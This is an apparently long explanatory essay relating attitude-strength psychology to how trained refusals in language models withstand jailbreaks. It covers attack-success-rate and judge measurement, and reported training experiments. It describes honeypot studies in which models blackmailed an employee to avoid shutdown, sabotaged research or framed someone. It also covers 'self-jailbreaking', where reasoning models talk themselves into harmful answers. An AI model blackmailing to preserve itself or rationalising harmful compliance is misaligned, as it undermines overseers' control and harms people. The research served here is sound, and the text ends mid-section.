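# What Makes Trained Dispositions Resist Adversarial Pressure

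## Attitude strength in people and trained behaviour in models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in training to do some things and refuse others. For example, a model will explain how vaccines work but refuse to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. A disposition is a stable tendency of this kind that a model learns in training and shows across many situations. People who want the refused material write prompts to get around the refusals, and some dispositions resist that pressure much better than others.

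Since the 1960s, social psychologists have studied why one person's opinion survives an hour of argument while another's gives way at the first objection. Four of their explanations carry over to models, at least as hypotheses. An opinion may hold because the person thought through the reasons for it, feels sure of it, finds that it fits with the rest of who they are, or has already met a weaker version of the attack. A fifth view, from machine learning, is that resistance depends on the mechanics of training (which examples the model saw and how deeply training altered the network) and not on attitudes.

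### What makes an attitude strong

Social psychologists define an attitude as a person's general evaluation of something, such as a politician, a rule at work or peanut butter. According to *Attitudes* (Tormala and Rucker, 2025), a chapter of the field's main handbook, an attitude is general because it sums up the person's thoughts, feelings and memories about the thing, and it is an evaluation because it is positive, negative or neutral. Persuasion is the attempt to change an attitude through communication, typically with a message that argues for the other side.

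Two people can like a candidate equally but differ in attitude strength, which affects how they respond when somebody argues with them. Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty gave the usual definition in 1995: "the extent to which attitudes manifest the qualities of durability and impactfulness" (quoted in Miller and Peterson, 2004). Durability covers resistance (the attitude survives an attack) and persistence (it is still there months later). Impact covers what the person does and how they take in new information. A voter with a strong liking for a candidate resists the other party's messages and turns up on election day.

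These are all outcomes. To explain why some attitudes have them and others don't, psychologists have proposed several possible causes, which they usually call predictors. These include how certain the person is, how much they know, how important the matter is to them, and how quickly the attitude comes to mind. Luttrell and Sawicki (2020), in *Attitude strength*, reviewed the research with the distinction between predictors and outcomes in mind, because correlations between the two had led to confusion about which was which.

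If the only evidence that an attitude is strong is that it withstood a message, its strength cannot explain why it withstood the message. "Strong attitudes resist" is then true by definition, and no experiment could count against it. To make a claim that could turn out false, a researcher has to measure something else before people see the message, such as how much thought they gave the question, and then test whether it predicts who gives way. The same problem arises with models. "The refusal held because the safety training was robust" explains nothing unless "robust" means something other than that the refusal held.

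The claims are sometimes false. Tormala and Rucker's best example is old work by the psychologist William McGuire on cultural truisms, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth every day. People endorsed these truisms in extreme terms, and extremity is a standard predictor of strength, yet opposing messages easily persuaded them because they had no practice in defending their beliefs. Siev and Petty (2026), in *Attitude strength and consumer behavior*, point to conditions under which even the familiar links reverse, so that less certain or more conflicted attitudes are more influential.

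Conner, Wilding and Norman (2022) tested eight predictors of attitude strength in *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability*. They surveyed 477 British adults three times, a month apart, about protective behaviours against COVID-19 such as wearing a face covering. They checked whether each predictor was linked to the attitude staying the same and to it matching later behaviour. Importance was the best predictor. Elaboration, the amount of thought behind the attitude, was the only one that did not predict stability when tested alone, and it did not strengthen the link between attitude and behaviour either. The study tested persistence and impact but not resistance, the feature that matters most for models, because nobody argued with the participants.

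Four terms from this literature need a definition.

Elaboration is how much a person thought about reasons when forming an attitude. Someone who worked through the case for and against a new tax has a more elaborated attitude towards it than someone who adopted a friend's opinion.

Certainty is a person's confidence in their attitude. Tormala and Rucker divide it into clarity, the sense of knowing what one's attitude is, and correctness, the sense that the attitude is the right one to have.

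Embeddedness is how closely an attitude is connected to a person's self-concept, values and knowledge. A vegetarian who sees avoiding meat as part of being a decent person would have to revise much of how they see themselves and what they value to drop that attitude.

Inoculation builds resistance to persuasion by exposing people in advance to weakened attacks on their view, along with refutations. McGuire proposed it by analogy with vaccines. Unlike the other three, which are features of the attitude itself, inoculation is something done to a person.

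### One dimension or several

Psychologists argued for a long time over whether certainty, knowledge, importance and the rest all measure a single underlying quantity. If they did, a researcher could measure any one of them, or average them, and call the result strength. The argument relied mostly on factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding a small number of hidden variables behind the correlations among many measured ones.

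Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008), in *Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength*, show that factor analysis could not settle the matter, because two forms of it led to opposite conclusions from the same correlations. They use data that Penny Visser collected in 1998 on attitudes to capital punishment and legal abortion. Exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groupings without specifying them in advance, gave two factors for both topics. Importance, knowledge and elaboration grouped together on one factor, and certainty, extremity and the agreement between thoughts and feelings on the other. Confirmatory factor analysis starts from a proposed grouping and measures how poorly it fits the data. When Visser proposed that importance and knowledge reflect one common factor, as the exploratory analysis had suggested, the model's error index was 0.37 for capital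 punishment and 0.39 for abortion, where 0.06 or less is acceptable. Treating importance and knowledge as separate lowered the index to 0.03 and 0.06.

Eaton and colleagues therefore proposed separating two properties based on whether their causes or effects differ, rather than on how well they correlate. By this test, the properties are distinct. Importance came from self-interest, core values and the concerns of people close to the respondent, while knowledge came from following the news. Importance and certainty both predicted that people would say they intended to vote, but only importance predicted that they actually voted. Repeating an attitude aloud made it come to mind faster without making people more certain of it, while repeated exposure to information made people more certain without making the attitude come to mind faster.

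The result hardest to reconcile with a single scale of attitude strength comes from people who read evidence on both sides of an issue. Those who cared more about the issue moved less towards the middle, while those who knew more about it moved further, though that effect was weaker. Both groups had "strong" attitudes by the usual checklist. Eaton and colleagues concluded that attitude strength is an "umbrella term" rather than a psychological quantity, and Tormala and Rucker, writing 17 years later, also treat its predictors as distinct.

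This seems right, so evidence that training on reasons makes a model's refusal more durable would not show whether certainty or embeddedness does too. Even the exploratory analyses put elaboration and certainty on different factors.

### How a model comes by a disposition

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights in two broad stages.

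In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. The trained model may continue a question with an answer, more questions, or a forum argument, since all of these occur in its training text. It has no settled tendency to refuse anything. If a document begins like a set of dangerous instructions, the most likely continuation is the rest of the instructions.

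Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers commonly begin by training the model to imitate example conversations that show the behaviour they want. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or other models grade them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly graded answers more likely. Much of this work now has little to do with safety, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* notes that improvements in capability also come increasingly from post-training. But a model mostly learns at this stage to refuse dangerous requests and, if all goes well, to answer harmless ones that merely look dangerous.

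Both stages change the odds of one kind of answer against another, so a "tendency" here is literally a probability, not a rule that the model looks up. A model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token and then drawing one. A setting called temperature governs how often it draws an unlikely token. The same model can therefore refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth.

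Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, gave Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, 50 harmful requests with no adversarial wording, repeating each one a hundred times. Under the stricter of their scoring methods, half of the requests got at least one harmful answer. They suggest that the training had produced "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion". The 50% figure is probably somewhat too high, because a hundred responses per request give the scoring method a hundred chances to wrongly mark one as harmful, and some of the responses were incoherent. Even so, a single refusal is weak evidence about a model's disposition.

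A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model do what it was trained to refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally treats it as a transformation that turns a plainly harmful request into another prompt with the same aim. The new prompt might set the request in fiction or translate it into a language that was rare in the model's training data. Some methods borrow persuasion techniques from human communication, while others use a computer to search for strings of characters that work on the model but that no person would find persuasive.

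All of this happens within a conversation and leaves the weights unchanged, so the next user gets the same model. Someone who can train the model further, however, can alter the weights and remove the disposition itself. Chouldechova and colleagues set such attacks aside as needing a separate analysis. The question of resistance to adversarial pressure likewise concerns prompts that work against a disposition that is still in place.

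A commercial chatbot also has protections outside the model. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes defence-in-depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring. A filter can block an answer that the model would have given, so a product may look more resistant than the model's trained disposition is.

With these terms in place, the human vocabulary translates roughly as follows. Whether the translation holds at every point is a separate question.

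| In people | In models |
|---|---|
| Attitude | Disposition: a stable tendency to behave in a certain way, produced by training |
| Persuasive message | Prompt; a hostile one is a jailbreak |
| Resistance to persuasion | A low attack success rate |
| Persistence over time | The behaviour lasts through a long conversation |
| Influence on thought and action | The behaviour shows in the model's written reasoning and in what it does with tools, as well as in its replies |
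| Elaboration | Training on the reasons for a behaviour in addition to the behaviour |
| Certainty | The measured probability of the behaviour, or the confidence the model states |
| Embeddedness | Training that ties the behaviour to the model's persona (the character it enacts, by default a helpful assistant) and to its other values and knowledge |
| Inoculation | Adversarial training: training the model to behave as intended on inputs chosen to make it fail |

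The row on certainty has two entries because psychologists face the same choice between two kinds of measure. *Attitude Strength* (2023), a review in the *Spanish Journal of Psychology*, recommends recognising that each strength property has a structural measure and a subjective one, and that both are useful. A model's probability of refusing could easily differ from its own report of how sure it is.

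### Measuring resistance

Attack success rate is nominally the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden behaviour, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that researchers usually count goals. A goal is one harmful request, and a study may make many attempts at it, so the reported figure depends on how the attempts are combined. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a paper on defences, lists several conventions: averaging over all the attempts, counting a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds, or counting it if any of several variants of the attack succeeds.

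These conventions can give very different results. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. When p is 1%, that chance is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 and 98% for 392.

The last number comes from an earlier study, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own method against 31% for a rival. Chouldechova and colleagues worked out that the 89% came from the best of 392 responses per request, while the rival got one. They also sent 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and this attack succeeded on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, though with a different scoring system, and most had scored below 60%.

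Some of that 83% comes from harmless requests. The set includes questions such as how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable policy. In the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues found that one request in ten would clearly violate OpenAI's rules if fulfilled. Answers to harmless questions raise the attack success rate without showing anything about resistance.

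A judge then decides whether each response counts as a success. The judge is nearly always a program, because human experts are slow and expensive. Early studies searched the response for stock refusal phrases and counted a success if they found none. Later studies train a classifier or give a language model a scoring guide.

Nguyen and colleagues compared these approaches on eight attacks and three small models. Translating requests into languages with little training data had a success rate of 96.0% when measured by the phrase search, 62.7% by a trained classifier, and 2.7% by a language model with a scoring guide for how specific and convincing the answer is. It ranked first among the eight attacks by the first two measures and last by the third. The results differed because in many responses the model simply translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. For attacks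 that used persuasion techniques, however, the scoring guide gave a higher average success rate than the classifier, at 52.7% (the highest of any method) compared with 6.7%.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) checked six jailbreak evaluators against human labels on two sets of responses. The best, JADES, breaks the harmful request into smaller questions and scores each one. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. The second result is stronger evidence, because the team that built JADES also assembled the first set. JailbreakBench, which asks a language model for one overall verdict, agreed with people on 85.5% of the second set. However, only 73 of the 330 responses in that set were real successes, so a high agreement rate can hide many false alarms, and roughly a third of the successes JailbreakBench reported were false.

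A judge's false alarm rate can differ between models, which can distort comparisons. The expected attack success rate it reports is the true success rate times the share of real successes it catches, plus the true failure rate times the share of failures it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems on which attacks truly succeed half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge catches 76% of real successes on the first system and wrongly flags 16% of failures, it will report 46%. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second, it will report 60%. The second system looks clearly weaker, but the whole difference comes from the judge's errors. A safety method that changes the style of a model's refusals could produce this effect, so researchers need to check the judge's error rates separately on each model they compare.

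## The view that reasons make a behaviour hold

The idea that careful thought makes an opinion resistant to change is part of the elaboration likelihood model, which the social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed from the late 1970s. Applied to language models, this idea suggests that a refusal will resist pressure better if training covers the reasons for refusing as well as the refusal.

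### Two routes to an opinion

By the 1970s, experiments on persuasion had produced contradictory results. Attributing a message to an expert made it more convincing in some experiments, made no difference in others and sometimes made it less convincing, and nobody could predict which would happen. Petty and Cacioppo (1986) argued in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* that the result depends on how hard the audience is thinking.

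In the elaboration likelihood model, elaboration is a matter of degree. People take the central route when they form an opinion by weighing the arguments, and the peripheral route when they rely on a simple cue, such as how trustworthy the speaker seems. They are more likely to take the central route when the matter affects them, they know enough to think it over, and they have few distractions.

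*Elaboration and Validation Processes* (Briñol and Petty, 2015) describes an experiment from 1981 that shows both routes. Students read a proposal for a new exam policy that would start either the next year or ten years later, too late to affect them. Some read strong arguments and others weak ones, and the experimenters attributed the proposal either to an expert or to someone with little credibility. Among students who expected to face the policy, strong arguments persuaded more than weak ones and the source made no difference, while among the others only the source mattered.

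According to the last of the model's seven postulates, attitudes that people change by the central route last longer, predict behaviour better and resist later persuasion better than attitudes they change by the peripheral route. Duane Wegener, Petty and two co-authors explain why in a chapter of a 2004 volume on resistance edited by Knowles and Linn. Thinking about an issue connects the attitude to other beliefs and feelings, which the person can use to answer an attack. These connections also give the person a motive to answer it, since abandoning the attitude would conflict with everything connected to it. This second explanation is very close to embeddedness, so an experiment that supports elaboration may also support embeddedness.

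### Experiments on resistance

In an early test, Petty and colleagues gave people a convincing message from three expert sources and led only some of them to think that the topic affected them. Both groups formed equally extreme opinions. A weak opposing message then shifted the opinions of the people without a personal stake more than those of the others. Wegener and his co-authors acknowledge that this result may not show resistance, because careful readers may simply have noticed that the first message was good and the second poor, and judged each on its merits.

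Curtis Haugtvedt and Wegener avoided the problem in 1994 by using two messages about building nuclear power plants, one in favour and one against, pretested to be equally strong. Half the participants read them in one order and half in the other, so each message served as the source of the opinion for one half and as the attack on it for the other. The experimenters told some participants that the plants might be built in their own and neighbouring states, and others that the sites were far away. The first message had more influence than the second when the plants were close to home, and less when they were far away. People with a personal stake also wrote down more counterarguments while reading the attack.

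This is better evidence for the seventh postulate, because the quality of the arguments cannot explain it. *Verbal Ability, Argument Order, and Attitude Formation* reports a similar pattern in a mock jury study. Jurors watched a video of an ambiguous confession and heard each side in turn explain why the confession supported its case. Jurors who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, tended to stay with the first explanation, while the others went with the later one. Thinking protected the view that jurors heard first, which was not necessarily the better one.

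In another chapter of the volume that Knowles and Linn edited, Bendik Samuelsen and Haugtvedt had students read an online newspaper editorial about either the practical or the pleasurable side of consumer goods, then an advertisement for the practical benefits of a new shampoo. Their earlier work had indicated that people think harder about an advertisement after reading an editorial on the same theme. Both groups liked the shampoo equally well after the advertisement. They then read either a strong or a weak attack on it (the strong one reported, for example, that more than half of the testers were unsatisfied). Students who had read the practical editorial resisted the strong attack better. The interaction was F(1, 77) = 7.13, a result that chance alone would produce about one time in a hundred. The study was small, with some 80 participants, and Samuelsen and Haugtvedt call the results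 tentative.

Briñol and Petty report the same effect for prejudice, a more serious subject. In work from 2013, a message in favour of a minority group reduced prejudice equally among people who could think about it carefully and people who could not, but the reduction lasted longer and resisted attack better in the first group.

Not all the evidence supports this view. Conner and colleagues' study of attitudes to COVID-19 precautions found no link between elaboration and stability, though it did not expose anyone to a counterargument. In Echard's *Implications of Effort Put into Forming an Attitude* (2020), students who reported thinking more about a case for admitting a fictitious country to the European Union moved further towards a later message against it. This was an undergraduate thesis with 173 participants, and it deserves little weight. The students who thought more may also have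 started out more favourable, which would have left them more room to move.

The best-known replication dispute over the model concerns an earlier step. According to Macmillan's *Need for Cognition*, Cacioppo and colleagues found in 1983 that students high in need for cognition favoured a proposed comprehensive exam more when the arguments for it were strong, while argument strength made less difference to students low in it. Many Labs 3, a 2016 project that repeated published studies at some twenty universities, did not reproduce this. Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu replied in 2017 that the project had changed the procedure in ways that would hide the effect. In their own experiment, they found the effect with a revised procedure but not with the project's.

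Neither side in that exchange went on to attack the students' opinions, so the exchange neither supports nor undermines the seventh postulate. It does affect how far we can trust need for cognition as a proxy for elaboration, and the jury study used it as one.

### The prediction for models

One test of the elaboration view is to train two copies of a model on examples of the same behaviour in the same situations, but include the assistant's reasons for acting that way in only one copy's examples. If the view applies to models, the copy trained with reasons should keep to the behaviour more often in situations that neither copy saw in training, including attacks. If the two copies do equally well, or if adding more examples without reasons works just as well as adding reasons, that would be evidence against the view.

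The comparison with humans is loose. Briñol and Petty note that elaboration, strictly speaking, means that a person adds something of their own to the information they receive. A training algorithm only raises the probability of text that someone has selected, and if that text contains reasons, the model becomes more likely to produce reasons. The experiments therefore test whether reasons in the training text make a behaviour more durable, which is a narrower claim than the psychological theory makes.

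### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, ran experiments close to this design. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop a kind of misbehaviour that Claude 4 models had shown in honeypot evaluations, which are staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one scenario, the model handles email for an organisation and learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him. Kutasov and colleagues traced this mainly to a gap in the models' safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without the software tools that a model uses when it acts on its own.

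The researchers first used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios much like the test, and further trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. Even after training on 30 million tokens of this data, the average rate of misbehaviour over three honeypots (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

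Kutasov and colleagues then gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote the transcripts, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and oppose deception, and deleted these instructions before training. The assistant still declined the bait in every example, but it now reasoned more about its ethics and values. Training on transcripts written with the best version of the instructions lowered the rate to about 3%. They repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the quantity of data does not explain the difference. Training on about 85 million tokens of this kind lowered the rate to about 1%.

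The published samples complicate this apparent evidence for reasons, because both datasets contained some. In a transcript written without the extra instructions, staff at a boat repair business suggest that the assistant sabotage a rival AI, and the assistant declines because sabotage would compromise its integrity and could create unpredictable risks. In a transcript written with the instructions, the assistant lists its obligations, concedes that the company is judging it by an unfair measure, and decides to object through proper channels. The second dataset therefore had more and better reasons, along with a more constructive plan.

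The third dataset was very different from the test. In its conversations, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security specialist for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure, explains why the decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour in the honeypots as much as the 85 million tokens of near-copies had.

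The advice dataset also scored best on a broader automated assessment of the model's behaviour. Training on near-copies improved the honeypot score but not the results of separate audits, and Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because it hides a problem without removing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on near-copies, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

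To make the advice dataset, the team had Claude draft and revise each scenario, then answer it under instructions to follow the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and act. Claude then reviewed the conversation with that part of the constitution at hand and rewrote the answer to fit it as closely as possible. Skipping the scenario revision made almost no difference, but skipping the final rewrite of the answers raised the misbehaviour rate from about 1% to 19%, not far below the model's starting rate of 22%.

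The 19% is hard to square with a simple version of the elaboration view. The unrewritten answers were also advice about ethical dilemmas, written by a model instructed to follow its constitution, and they presumably contained plenty of reasons, yet they barely helped. A defender could fairly reply that the elaboration likelihood model does not predict that bad arguments will work, since students in the exam experiment who thought hard rejected the weak ones. But the rewriting may also have changed the answers' tone, how specific they were, or how consistently they took the same side. Kutasov and colleagues did not separate these effects, so it is safer to attribute the improvement to "better answers" than to "better reasons".

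### Documents, stories and later training

Kutasov and colleagues then tried teaching the constitution directly through synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that present a fact or a character as real. Their documents imitated blog posts, podcast transcripts, academic papers and other kinds of text found in pretraining data. They also included fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, with a narrator explaining each character's thoughts and reasons for acting. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in models that otherwise had only generic conversational training. The constitution does not mention these test scenarios, and the stories did not target them.

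A model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it, but the experimental models that remembered it better also gave better answers to open questions about their values and resorted to blackmail less often. Some of this may just reflect the amount of training, since the larger document sets would probably improve all three.

Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of between 1.3 and 3. Kutasov and colleagues had hoped the stories would convey good decision-making and something like good mental health, but they say they do not know which ingredient reduced misbehaviour, and that any set of stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough. If so, the stories may have changed what sort of character the model predicts an AI will be, and the reasons in them may have been incidental. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved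 much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

Later training can wear a disposition away, so the team also checked whether the gains lasted. They took four versions of a small Claude model, one with generic training and three also trained on the constitution documents, and gave them reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The advantage from the documents remained afterwards, and the two kinds of training worked better together than either did alone. Research on attitude strength calls this kind of lasting effect persistence. The result shows that the effect survives further training of a friendly kind, which is a much easier test than withstanding a hostile user.

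Another experiment used no reasons. The team took ordinary training conversations containing harmful requests and, without changing the requests, added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the model did not need. Performance on the honeypots then improved faster during training. The gain was small, but it came from variety alone. Variety could also explain part of the advice dataset's advantage, since its topics ranged from power grids to copyright disputes, while the near-copies shared one basic plot.

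### Explained rules and longer rules

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), a second group connected with Anthropic, varied the reasons more directly. They added a stage between pretraining and the usual finetuning on conversations. In this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its model spec, the developer's written description of how the model should behave. A handful of good examples fits many different principles, and the documents are meant to clarify which one the developer intends.

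One experiment trained two copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's attributed them to a liking for American culture. Both copies then learned the preferences from the same conversations. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Since the conversations were identical, the difference must have come from the explanations. The experiment shows that reasons affect how a behaviour generalises, but it did not test whether they help the behaviour withstand adversarial pressure.

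The more serious test used honeypots of the kind described above, in which a model working as a company's email agent reads that it may be replaced. Li and colleagues wrote a spec that discusses self-preservation, including why a fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why the end may not justify the means. They combined training on documents about the spec with finetuning on simple conversations. Average misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in the open model Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, also an open model. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone produced a reduction close to this size.

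Li and colleagues compared their method with deliberative alignment, an older way of putting reasons into training that Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024. Deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of its safety policies and trains it to reason about them in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Finetuning in this style left misbehaviour at 48% and 14% in the two models. However, Li and colleagues did not test OpenAI's full method, because they copied only its first stage and left out the reinforcement learning that follows.

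The documents' advantage also shrank as the amount of finetuning data grew. On Qwen3-32B, finetuning with written reasoning caught up once there were enough examples (the largest set had 80,000), and both methods then brought misbehaviour close to zero. On this test, the documents let finetuning reach the same result with a tenth of the conversations, though a harder test might still show a difference between the methods.

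Li and colleagues made the comparison most directly relevant to the elaboration view, using three specs built on the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third expanded each rule into many detailed subrules. They matched the second and third specs in length and used equal amounts of training data for all three. This controls for length, which *Teaching Claude Why* leaves open as an explanation, since adding reasons to a spec normally also makes it longer.

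Both additions reduced misbehaviour compared with the bare rules. The explanations had a clearer advantage on one error, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify something harmful. In Qwen2.5-32B this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations. In Qwen3-32B the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. So some of the benefit of explaining a rule comes from saying more about it, and the rest seems to come from making the rule harder to twist. Attackers who argue with a model are often trying to twist a rule, so this result is more promising for resisting jailbreaks than the headline figures are.

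### From honeypots to jailbreaks

In a honeypot, the situation tempts the model to do something harmful itself, usually to protect its position or its goal, without anyone arguing for it. In a jailbreak, a person asks for help with something harmful and can reword the request after each refusal. Honeypots therefore test whether a disposition guides action in an unfamiliar setting, while jailbreaks test whether it survives an attack. Attitude research draws a similar distinction between impact and durability. Psychologists learned not to infer one from the other, and the same caution applies to inferring jailbreak resistance from honeypot results, or the reverse.

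Kutasov and colleagues object to training on near-copies of the honeypots because they regard blackmail as a symptom of a much broader failure. They consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as weakness to a specific jailbreak. On their account, reasons are most useful when developers cannot list the relevant situations in advance. This may include jailbreaks as a class, because attackers keep inventing new ones, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test this.

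Deliberative alignment is more relevant. Guan and colleagues reported that it made OpenAI's models both harder to jailbreak and less prone to over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that look harmful. The reduction in over-refusal matters as much as the resistance to jailbreaks, because a model that refused everything would also resist every jailbreak. But Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, cite later attacks that succeeded against reasoning models by exploiting their reasoning, even after safety training of this kind.

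### When reasoning undoes a refusal

Models that misbehave often give reasons too. In the transcripts that Kutasov and colleagues published, a model about to commit blackmail calls the situation "an ethical gray area" and argues that it must stay in operation to serve its goal. A model that has learned to reason before acting has also learned to produce justifications, and these may not favour refusal.

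Yong and Bach studied this in open models that had been given extra training in mathematics, science or programming to improve their reasoning. They gave the models 313 plainly harmful requests with no adversarial wording. Before the extra training, the models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time. Afterwards, the rate was between 60% and 95%. The threshold for counting an answer as harmful was low, at 2 on a five-point scale, so these figures probably include some mild answers, but the same threshold was used before and after.

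In 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, the chain of thought contained what Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking. The model supplied an excuse that the user had not offered, for instance that the person asking probably had a legitimate purpose. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had identified the request as harmful earlier in the same chain of thought. When asked only to classify the requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. Yong and Bach also searched one model's open training data for phrases typical of these excuses and found none, which suggests that the excuses did not come from the training examples.

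An excuse might be only a by-product of a decision to comply that the model would have made anyway. To test this, Yong and Bach stopped one model whenever it wrote an excuse and regenerated the sentence until the excuse was gone. They also measured activity inside the network that tracks how harmful the model takes a request to be and how inclined it is to comply. Excuses lowered perceived harmfulness and raised the inclination to comply, while the replacement sentences barely changed either. This is good evidence that excuses contribute to compliance, but they cannot fully explain it, because every model gave many harmful answers without one.

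This doesn't refute Petty and Cacioppo, because their seventh postulate is about thinking while an attitude forms, and self-jailbreaking happens later, when a model is deciding how to answer a request. Petty and Cacioppo also allow for biased thinking, in which a person's motives influence which thoughts come to mind. But they expect someone who formed an opinion carefully to use the same knowledge later to defend it. These models correctly recognised that the request was harmful, then reasoned their way into complying. Yong and Bach point to an earlier finding that reasoning models become much safer when prevented from thinking before they answer, which is close to the opposite of what an elaboration theorist would expect.

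To fix this, they retrained one of the models on its 1,000 science and puzzle examples plus 50 examples of reasoning from written safety policies to a suitable response. The new model refused more than 95% of the harmful requests and did as well as before on mathematics and science.

The model's chains of thought suggest that the elaboration view does not fully explain how a few examples with good reasons restored a behaviour that a thousand unrelated examples had damaged. About 37% of the model's safe answers still came after an excuse of the old kind. Yong and Bach found that the added examples had made the model less inclined to comply in general, so it would reason towards helping and then refuse anyway. Fifty refusals without reasons might have had much the same effect.

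## The view that certainty makes a behaviour hold

Certainty is a judgement that a person makes about one of their own opinions, such as feeling sure that they are right to like a new restaurant. The usual prediction is that someone who feels surer will keep that opinion longer when a friend criticises the restaurant. For language models, the corresponding prediction is that a behaviour survives pressure better when the model is more confident in it.

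### What certainty does in people

The research review *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014) gives several reasons why certainty might protect an opinion. People who feel sure may demand more evidence before they change their minds. They may also argue back harder because they expect to win, or pay little attention to an attack because they feel no need for more information.

Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker showed in 2007 that the two parts of certainty, clarity (knowing what one thinks) and correctness (thinking it is right), have different causes. People who expressed their opinion repeatedly became clearer about it, while people who heard that most of their peers agreed with them became more convinced that it was correct. In the last of the four experiments, clarity and correctness each independently made people harder to persuade. The finding that repetition increases clarity seems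 to conflict with Eaton and colleagues' report that repeating an attitude aloud does not make people more certain of it. Both could be true if the earlier research measured mainly correctness.

Resisting an attack can make people more certain. In a 2002 experiment, Tormala and Petty asked people to argue against a message, telling some that its arguments were strong and others that they were weak. Everyone read the same text, and neither group moved towards its position. People who believed they had resisted strong arguments became more certain of their original opinion, while the others did not. Follow-up experiments in 2004 found this gain mainly among people who had thought hard about the message, so it depends partly on elaboration. But people who resist a message and notice that they struggled become less certain, according to *Consumer Conviction and Commitment*.

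This makes correlations between certainty and resistance hard to interpret. If resisting persuasion makes people more certain, then some people are certain because their opinion was already resistant, and the two would correlate even if certainty contributed nothing to resistance.

### Whether certainty causes resistance

In a master's thesis, *Attitude-Relevant Thought, Attitude Certainty, and Resistance to Persuasion*, DeAngelis (2012) checked the studies that researchers usually cite for a causal effect of certainty and found that most of them tested something else. One tested whether false information about a person affects how others grade that person's homework. Another examined conformity in small groups when people give their judgements in public. These studies did not present people with arguments against an opinion they held.

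DeAngelis counted only one real test, the last experiment by Petrocelli and colleagues, and argued that it was flawed because the experimenters had changed students' certainty by telling them that most or few other students agreed with them. Students who heard that most agreed could have taken the opposing message for a minority view, while those who heard that few agreed could have taken it for the majority view. Majority views tend to be more persuasive, so certainty may have had nothing to do with the result.

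DeAngelis tried instead to raise certainty by having students think about an issue. About half of 199 students spent seven minutes writing about a proposed increase in their university's tuition fees, and the rest wrote about volunteering. At least a week later, half of those who returned read a message in favour of the increase. Students who had written about fees were no more certain than the others (5.09 against 5.26 on a seven-point scale). The instructions had asked for arguments on both sides, which may have left some students more doubtful.

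DeAngelis could still check whether students who were more certain to begin with moved less after reading the message. Any difference was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.733). Each extra point of certainty did roughly halve the odds that a student's opinion would change at all, but this was just as true of students who had read no message, so it is evidence of persistence rather than resistance. It may not even be evidence of persistence, because the most certain students were also the most opposed to the increase, and a student who has already picked the lowest score on the scale is quite likely to pick it again.

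The thesis cannot show that certainty has no effect, because its manipulation failed and only 72 students read the message and completed both surveys. Its criticism of the literature is more useful, though DeAngelis counts only one experiment that manipulated certainty and then attacked the opinion, leaving out some from 2008.

### When certainty weakens an opinion

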